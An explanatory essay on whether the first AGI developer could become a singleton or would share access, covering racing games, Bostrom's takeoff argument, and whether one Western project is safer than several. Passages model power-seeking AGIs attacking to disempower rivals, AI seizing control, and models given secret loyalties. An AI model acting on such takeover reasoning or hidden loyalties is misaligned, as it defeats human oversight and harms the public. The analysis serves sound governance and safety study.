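# Singleton or shared access: coordination among AI developers as the first AGI approaches

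## What is the choice between a singleton and shared access?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and the first to succeed will be the only one that has it, at least for a while. It could use that lead to put itself, or its government, permanently on top. The result would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any challenge to its control. The company could instead choose shared access, which means any arrangement that gives others a part in the AGI, such as selling use of it, giving it away, or dividing the money, the shares or the decisions.

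AI developers make much of this choice before anyone has an AGI. A company that expects a rival to take everything has a strong reason to hurry, and therefore to cut back on safety work, which is slow.

### AGI and alignment

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent with tests that psychologists use on people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher standard, requiring a system to be as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) define AGI as AI that can substitute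 for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against the term itself, on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so cannot be used to measure generality.

The exact threshold for AGI matters less here than whether an AI would let its holder dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think racing is a mistake even for the likely winner, point out that those who do want to race could plausibly aim for any AI that powerful, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI.

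Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A developer that builds a very powerful system but fails to align it does not gain a singleton, because the power may end up with the machine. Successful alignment makes the system obey, but it does not determine whom the system obeys or for what purpose, so even a perfectly aligned AGI could serve a would-be dictator.

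### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

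A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with no government. It could arise from a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can spot those who do not, joining benefits even people who never believed in it. If everyone then joins, and the code is strict enough about what to do, the whole world acts as though it had one decision-maker. A singleton can contain any number of independent people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

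These very different arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on that ability. A singleton could end arms races, stop a scramble for space that used up the resources at stake, and check evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. It could also keep a state or small elite with a decisive technological lead from harming or plundering the rest of humanity. But Bostrom saw that such an elite might form a singleton of its own, so this protection works only if a better singleton already exists.

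His case against a singleton is that everything depends on it going well. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it or invade it, its people can leave, and ideas from better-run places can spread to it. Under a bad singleton there would be no other states to do this, nowhere to go and no outside ideas, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Trying to create one by force while others still have considerable power would also be dangerous.

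Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long-term trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and nation states to international bodies. This is weak evidence for a forecast, and it doesn't indicate when a singleton would form or who would be in charge. He also described a quicker route, in which a breakthrough in AI gives one agency a decisive lead that it uses to stop others from catching up. A lead of that size is now known as a decisive strategic advantage.

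### Degrees of sharing

A developer gives away the least when it sells use of its system. Customers send requests to computers the developer runs. The developer keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model), sets the price, and can cut anyone off.

Releasing the model itself goes further. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Some options fall in between. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes how the company released its language model GPT-2 in stages and gave a small number of research partners access in the meantime.

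Sharing profits gives other people money without changing who makes the decisions. Sharing ownership usually gives them a vote too, though a company can issue non-voting shares. Sharing control goes furthest, letting outsiders help decide what the system learns to do, when it goes into use, and whether to switch it off.

The order is rough, because a stranger with a data centre and a released model may have more practical power than a small shareholder ever will. It still helps in interpreting what companies promise. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects the concentration of power "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Shubham (2026), in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*, reports that the company also considers wider access insufficient unless governance broadens as well. That concession is important because billions of people could use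 an AGI every day while one firm held the weights and could shut the system off.

A world could have both a singleton and shared access, or neither, because the number of agencies at the top is separate from the number of people with a stake in the AGI. Suppose all the leading developers merged into a joint AGI project. They would share ownership and control with one another, but the merger would also remove the parties best placed to challenge the project, which could then become a singleton. A democratic world republic would be a singleton in which everyone shared control. If five companies each built an AGI and kept it to themselves, the world would have neither a singleton nor any sharing.

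### Why no developer decides alone

The worry about racing is older than today's systems. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. It treats coordination as the way to avoid races in which developers skip or shorten safety work to move faster.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose each of two developers, A and B, can either be careful, doing the safety work even when that slows it down, or race. Careful developers may still compete hard on everything else. The numbers in the tables below are invented, and only their order determines the type of game. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

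In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Promises alone do not help, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

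The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together, or go off separately after hares:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer now does best by being careful if the other is careful (4 rather than 3), but still does best by racing if the other races (2 rather than 0). The game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing course alone, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is better for A when *p* is above two thirds.

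That threshold falls as the payoff for mutual restraint grows. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine. A sceptic would choose different numbers. Askell and colleagues make a point that depends less on the numbers chosen, which is that any change of payoffs or expectations that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

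### How risk turns one game into the other

The incentives in the prisoner's dilemma can change if racing is dangerous. If racing alone has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with 0, the lone racer's average payoff falls from 5 to 5(1 − *q*). When *q* is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 each developer gets when both are careful, so a developer that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too.

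Both developers may still race, however. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the same risk applies when both race. A developer facing a racer then gets 0.5 by racing too, which is poor but better than the 0 it would get by being careful. The risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is possible but not certain.

Abraham and colleagues find the same switch in a fuller model of two countries. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A careful country beats a racing one with probability *x* < 0.5, and if either races, both lose *c*. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, but if *c* is larger, mutual care becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x*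 = 0.25, the switch happens at *c* = 2.

Both models assume that a careful developer faces the full danger as soon as its rival races, and that a second racer adds nothing to it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows how much the conclusions depend on that assumption. His players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A player who starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players.

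Suppose the damage from two launches adds up. If *r* is below 1/2, both players launch and both are better off. If it is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1, a launch hurts even the player who makes it, so neither should launch whatever the other does. But such systems may either always ruin everyone or never do, in which case a second launch makes nothing worse and any *r* above 1 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be highly flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other is no safer going without them. He suspects the truth lies somewhere between the two versions.

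The pattern also survives when firms can change speed from moment to moment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and that at middling risk racing and pacing are both possible. At high risk only pacing is left. (Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.)

This assumes that the developers agree about the danger, and they may not. Suppose A puts *q* at 0.1 and B puts it at 0.6. A believes a lone racer gets 4.5, so it sees a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that it should race. B believes a lone racer gets 2, so it sees a stag hunt and would be careful if A were. But B can work out that A will race, and B then gets nothing by being careful and 0.4 by racing, so it races too. One optimist is enough to start a race that both would prefer to avoid, since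 even A expects only 0.9 from the race and would get 3 if both were careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) stresses the same point about states, which act on how harmful they believe a catastrophe would be, whatever the true harm.

Sharing the winnings can also remove the incentive to race. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, which has no risk of disaster, a contract obliges a lone racer to hand over 45 percent of its winnings. Racing alone then yields 2.75, less than the 3 each developer gets when both are careful. A developer that stays careful while its rival races receives 2.25, more than the 1 it would get by racing too. Each developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A 45 percent chance of disaster would reduce the lone racer's payoff by the same amount, but the loser would still get nothing, so developers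 would still fear coming second. The contract's weakness is that it falls due when the winner may be strong enough to ignore it.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. The best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. Conitzer also lists several start-ups working on recursive self-improvement, including one named Recursive.

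In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported the idea. The companies have no binding agreement to pace development.

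## Could the first developer pull far enough ahead to become a singleton?

A developer that fears losing everything to a rival must believe the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. The best-known argument that the first AGI could bring such an advantage comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's argument

The argument has five steps, and each needs a premise of its own.

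1. One project gets ahead. This requires that the leading projects don't all arrive together. Judging by earlier technology races, Bostrom expected the runner-up to trail by somewhere between a few months and a few years.
2. AI research speeds itself up through recursive self-improvement. This requires the AI's contribution to research to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.
3. The gap widens faster than rivals can close it. Rivals must be unable to copy, buy or rediscover what the leader has in time.
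4. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Skill at research has to turn into money, weapons, control of computers or influence over people before anyone can respond.
5. The leader uses its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not impose a world government. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI would be freer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold back human organisations.

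For the second step, Bostrom offered a simple equation in which the speed of improvement equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of making progress. If the AI does most of the work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, but only linearly if the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence.

Exponential growth alone doesn't increase a leader's relative advantage. If two projects follow the same curve with doubling time *d*, and one is ahead by time *L*, the leader's capability is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks, either for both projects or for the leader alone.

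Bostrom thought the answer depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If it lasted days, two projects would probably not be going through it at the same time, so a single winner would be likely. A takeoff lasting decades would probably leave several powerful projects, and one lasting months or years could end either way.

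### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the question as a comparison of times. Their "polarity problem" is how likely the future is to have a single dominant superintelligence (a unipolar outcome) rather than several (a multipolar one).

Their simplest model has two power-seeking AGIs. Each goes through a takeoff, after which it can plan an attack or a defence. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The first AGI is ready to strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after its lag (how much later it started), its takeoff time and its defence time. The model gives both the same takeoff time, which cancels out, so the first AGI ends up alone if

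attack time < lag time + defence time.

In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 units of time to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 units after the leader. The leader wins because its attack is ready at 100 and the defence is not ready until 101. This comparison favours the leader because the defender's lag is added to its preparation time. If attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, the first AGI wins even with almost no head start.

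The probability of a lone winner depends heavily on the estimated lag and on how long attacks and defences are expected to take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 92 percent if the lag is expected to be months and attacks and defences are expected to take days. The probability is about 0.3 percent if the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days on average and a defence takes 3, with a few days' uncertainty about each.

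Takeoff time, which Bostrom emphasized, drops out only because the model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long. If the second AGI's takeoff lasts longer, perhaps because the leader has bought up the chips, the extra time is also added to the right-hand side and helps the leader. A faster takeoff could also matter by producing a more capable attacker.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research to assess whether attack or defence is quicker. When each side has found only one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker gets in. A defender that invests enough to find nearly all the flaws can keep attackers out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck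 has moved from finding flaws to patching them. Slow patching favours the attacker for now. But permanently disempowering a rival takes much more than breaking into its computers, and nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take.

The leader also has to want to attack. In a later version of the model, it attacks only if the expected value of trying exceeds the value of leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 0, it needs more than a 60 percent chance of success. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −10, it needs more than 80 percent. The model concerns AGIs acting for themselves, but a company or government controlling an AGI would face the same calculation.

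### What narrows a lead

Rivals can learn from the leader without its consent. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, notes that repeating something known to work is easier than exploring the unknown, so even a vague idea of what the leader did can save a rival a lot of time. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

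Selling access to an AI also narrows the lead, because rivals can use the system for their own research. A leader could instead keep its best system to itself and devote all of its output to self-improvement, which *Paths to singleton* treats as a plausible route to a singleton. But the leader would lose revenue, and frontier developers need a great deal of money for chips.

A rival could close the gap very quickly by stealing the leader's technology. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and possibly the weights too. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and would have to keep up with whatever the leader built next.

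Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's two closest competitors. Staff moves can also widen a lead, since the best researchers often want to work for whichever project is ahead.

Computing power limits how much a leader can gain from AIs that are better at research, because ideas have to be tested and tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AIs. In this model, ten times the labour with the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a rival with twice the leader's research compute could keep pace if the leader had 76 percent more labour.

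Some steps are slow no matter how intelligent the AI is. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion among the possible limits on AI progress, and notes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Human review has already become a bottleneck at the company because its AI model, Claude, writes code faster than people can check it. If AI made 90 percent of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

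Delays of this kind can also change the result in the polarity model, because a fixed head start matters less when attack and defence both take longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein revise their example so that scarce resources make both take 50 percent longer. The attack now takes 150 units and the defence 75, while the lag is still 51. The second AGI survives because its defence is ready at 126 units, before the attack is complete.

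### How large the leads are in late 2026

Hardly any lead separates the top developers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February.

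Models with downloadable weights trail proprietary ones by months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long they took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters most for attack and defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model performs as well as the best proprietary models did six to seven months earlier.

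These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they can show that released models are close in capability but would miss a secret lead. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, and a company that wanted to hide a large lead could release less.

### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

Anthropic has published the most evidence on this question. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

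Claude is much stronger at carrying out research than at choosing what research to do. On a test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's models went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also asked Claude to suggest the next step at points where its researchers had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

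*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with around 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

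Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. This matters for the second step of Bostrom's argument, because an AI can improve its own code much faster than its developer can buy more chips.

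Forecasters who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what follows. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but sees only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

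Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought and the third a little stronger. His main doubt is about the second. A doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without continued acceleration.

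A singleton also requires the acceleration to favour one developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's findings fit what both OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own progress. If the leading companies all speed up together, none of them will necessarily pull ahead.

### What a three-month lead could become

METR also measures time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months in November 2026, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours.

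Suppose the leader has a model with a time horizon of 27 hours, its rival is three months behind, and both developers' time horizons double every 3.6 months. Three months is 0.83 of a doubling, so the leader's time horizon is 2^0.83, or about 1.8, times its rival's, which is about 15 hours. Now suppose the leader automates much of its research and its doubling time halves to 1.8 months, while the rival's stays at 3.6. Six months later, the leader's time horizon is about 270 hours and the rival's is about 48, a ratio of about 5.7. At its current speed, the rival would need nine months to reach the level the leader has already reached.

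If the rival achieves the same speed-up three months after the leader does, the ratio settles at about 3.2 and the rival stays three months behind. If the rival steals the leader's weights instead, the ratio drops to 1. So the lead depends more on how long only the leader has the speed-up than on its initial three-month head start.

We can't conclude that the leader in this example is 5.7 times as powerful, partly because time horizons don't measure ability on an even scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

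METR's time horizon trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. It is less clear that test results carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths implied by test scores were 33 times what OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times what Google had measured in its own. Models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff thought none of the evaluations were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

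Power also depends on things that AI tests don't measure, such as money, chips, factories, allies and the law. A rival with a weaker system can still guard its data centres, go to court or ask its government for help. But a small lead could be enough if it included one decisive ability, such as a way to disable every rival's computers faster than they could be repaired.

### How likely a lone winner looks

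The case that the first developer could become a singleton is stronger than it was a year ago. AI is already speeding up AI research at at least one leading company, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, and AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. These are early signs of the second step in Bostrom's argument and lend some support to the fourth.

The third step is much weaker. The leading companies are nearly level, models that anyone can download are three to seven months behind, and a developer that sells its AI also helps its competitors. The fourth step has even less support, since nobody has shown how a few months' lead in research would give one company power over the others, let alone over states with armies.

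Several powerful developers therefore look more likely than a single winner. That judgment is based on leads that outsiders can see. It would be least reliable if one company automated its research first, stopped selling its best systems and kept its methods secret for a year, because its rivals would then know least about the danger to them while it was growing fastest.

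## Which would be safer, one dominant project or several?

Even if several powerful developers are more likely than one, governments and companies could still choose to create a single one by merging projects or helping the leader shut out the others. Whether that would be wise depends partly on how many chances people will get to align a very powerful AI.

Some writers call the two futures AI monotheism and AI polytheism. Under monotheism, one AI becomes a singleton, so alignment has to work the first time and who builds the AI matters enormously. Under polytheism, many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. If the first is badly made, people can learn from it before they build the next, and a developer that comes second loses some customers but survives.

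Those extra attempts are valuable because the alignment methods that now work reasonably well came from trial and error on earlier systems. Alignment researchers in 2015 had seen nothing like GPT-4, and would hardly have known where to begin if they had needed to align it on the first try. But more attempts help only if the first failure leaves people able to try again.

### Spending a lead on safety

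A developer with no close rival can stop for six months to fix a problem without losing its lead. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to countries. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" over China and then "cash in" part of it on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States would use its lead for safety. The Trump administration wants AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. The plan also depends on China not intervening while the United States builds a superintelligence, although states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

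Having several developers is also risky, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and launching it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. A single, equally careful project would have a 10 percent chance.

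This comparison may understate the risk from a single project, which could make more mistakes if no outsiders could criticise it. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that the other four developers' AIs might help contain the bad one. If they succeeded three times in four, the chance of disaster would fall back to about 10 percent. They would succeed much less often if AI gave attackers the advantage, for instance by making it easy to invent new biological weapons.

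Competing projects could also slow down without merging. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan and explains that private companies would solve alignment step by step while regulators set a minimum standard, with the evidence public so that anyone could check the regulators' work. This would combine the slower pace of a single project with the outside criticism that several projects allow, but it requires two rival governments to agree.

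### Stopping others from building something catastrophic

A dominant project could also prevent everyone else from creating a technology too dangerous to exist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes the best-known argument for wanting some actor to have this power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

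Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and he considers this a matter of luck.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

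- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction despite the threat of punishment. In today's population, that would be over 8,000 people.

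Bostrom sees two general remedies. States could watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack, and a global authority could compel states to cooperate. At the extreme, everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would look for suspicious behaviour. He calculated that this would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost $140 per person per year. A singleton could apply both remedies, whereas a world with many independent AGIs might be unable to apply either. Misuse would be easiest if developers released the weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, accepts that open-weight models help prevent the concentration of power but says they require strong defences against misuse.

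The economist Robin Hanson objected to the hypothesis in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also thought extreme, unlikely cases were a poor basis for policy, partly because equally extreme cases might count against stronger government. Bostrom had deliberately said little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and Hanson wanted someone to search for new drawbacks as hard as Bostrom had searched for new benefits.

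Hanson's 2018 point about computers is much less convincing now that AI is so good at finding software flaws. His broader doubt remains reasonable, and Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it is an argument for a reliable way to stop dangerous acts. States could try to build that through treaties and inspections without giving anyone a monopoly on AGI, and a company with that monopoly would still lack a police force.

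### Correcting mistakes and changing values

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that safety comes from error correction, and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. It therefore calls for an open research commons that can do frontier AI research.

The comparison with aviation holds for mistakes that people can learn from afterward. Investigators can study a crashed aircraft, but an AI that seized control would not let them investigate. Outside critics would therefore be most useful before AI became that powerful, when a secretive single project would not have them.

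Rivals can also limit what a leader does with its power. A developer that could defeat any one competitor might still lose to several acting together, and weaker competitors have good reason to ally. This check fails if the leader becomes stronger than all of them combined, or if it can disable them before they organise.

A dominant project would also have to decide early whose values its AI should serve. If someone had made such a decision permanent in 1800, it might have preserved slavery, with no rival society left to show a better way.

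Competition among AIs could erode good values too. One AI might reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a year, while another spends some of its resources on helping people and grows by 8 percent. If they start out equal, the first will be about six times as large after a century. A tax on both could remove the selfish AI's advantage, but only if some government were strong enough to collect it. A world of many AIs would therefore need a good deal of central authority to remain good for people.

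### Forethought's analysis of a single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, applies many of these arguments to a choice the United States might actually face, between one Western project and several. It compares the two options on racing, concentration of power and information security. China is outside the Western effort in either case, so even a single Western project would not be a singleton unless it went on to dominate China.

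A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. Separate companies also have some reason to compete on safety. They can expose faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

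A single Western project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development, which could give the United States a large enough lead to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several, and it might provoke China to do something drastic, such as blockade Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would also be politically harder when it mattered most.

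Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Nobody would force the project to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. The project would also grow closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

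In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. The group might give the AI secret loyalties, a hidden tendency to serve particular people, and with fewer independent experts these loyalties would be more likely to go unnoticed. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that a monopoly intended to keep superintelligence from foreign dictators could empower a dictator at home.

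The government could write limits into the project's design, such as banning the project from political lobbying or letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought replies that competing companies share their technology because they would otherwise go out of business, whereas a single project would share only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had huge amounts of power.

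A single project offers thieves fewer targets and can spend more on information security for each one. If three projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. Forethought expects thieves to try much harder to rob a single project, and to start sooner, but the risk of theft might still be below 49 percent. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AI. It also warns that a careless central project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

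Forethought thinks a single project would do more to keep model weights away from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the means to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive to do so.

Forethought concludes that one project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but that the question is very uncertain. It lists ways it could be wrong. Good security might be possible only in a single project. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. China might be unable to speed up much, perhaps for lack of chips. Somebody might design limits that effectively bind a single project. Or the danger of AI taking over might outweigh the danger of people abusing power. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, which it acknowledges is lower than many others' estimates.

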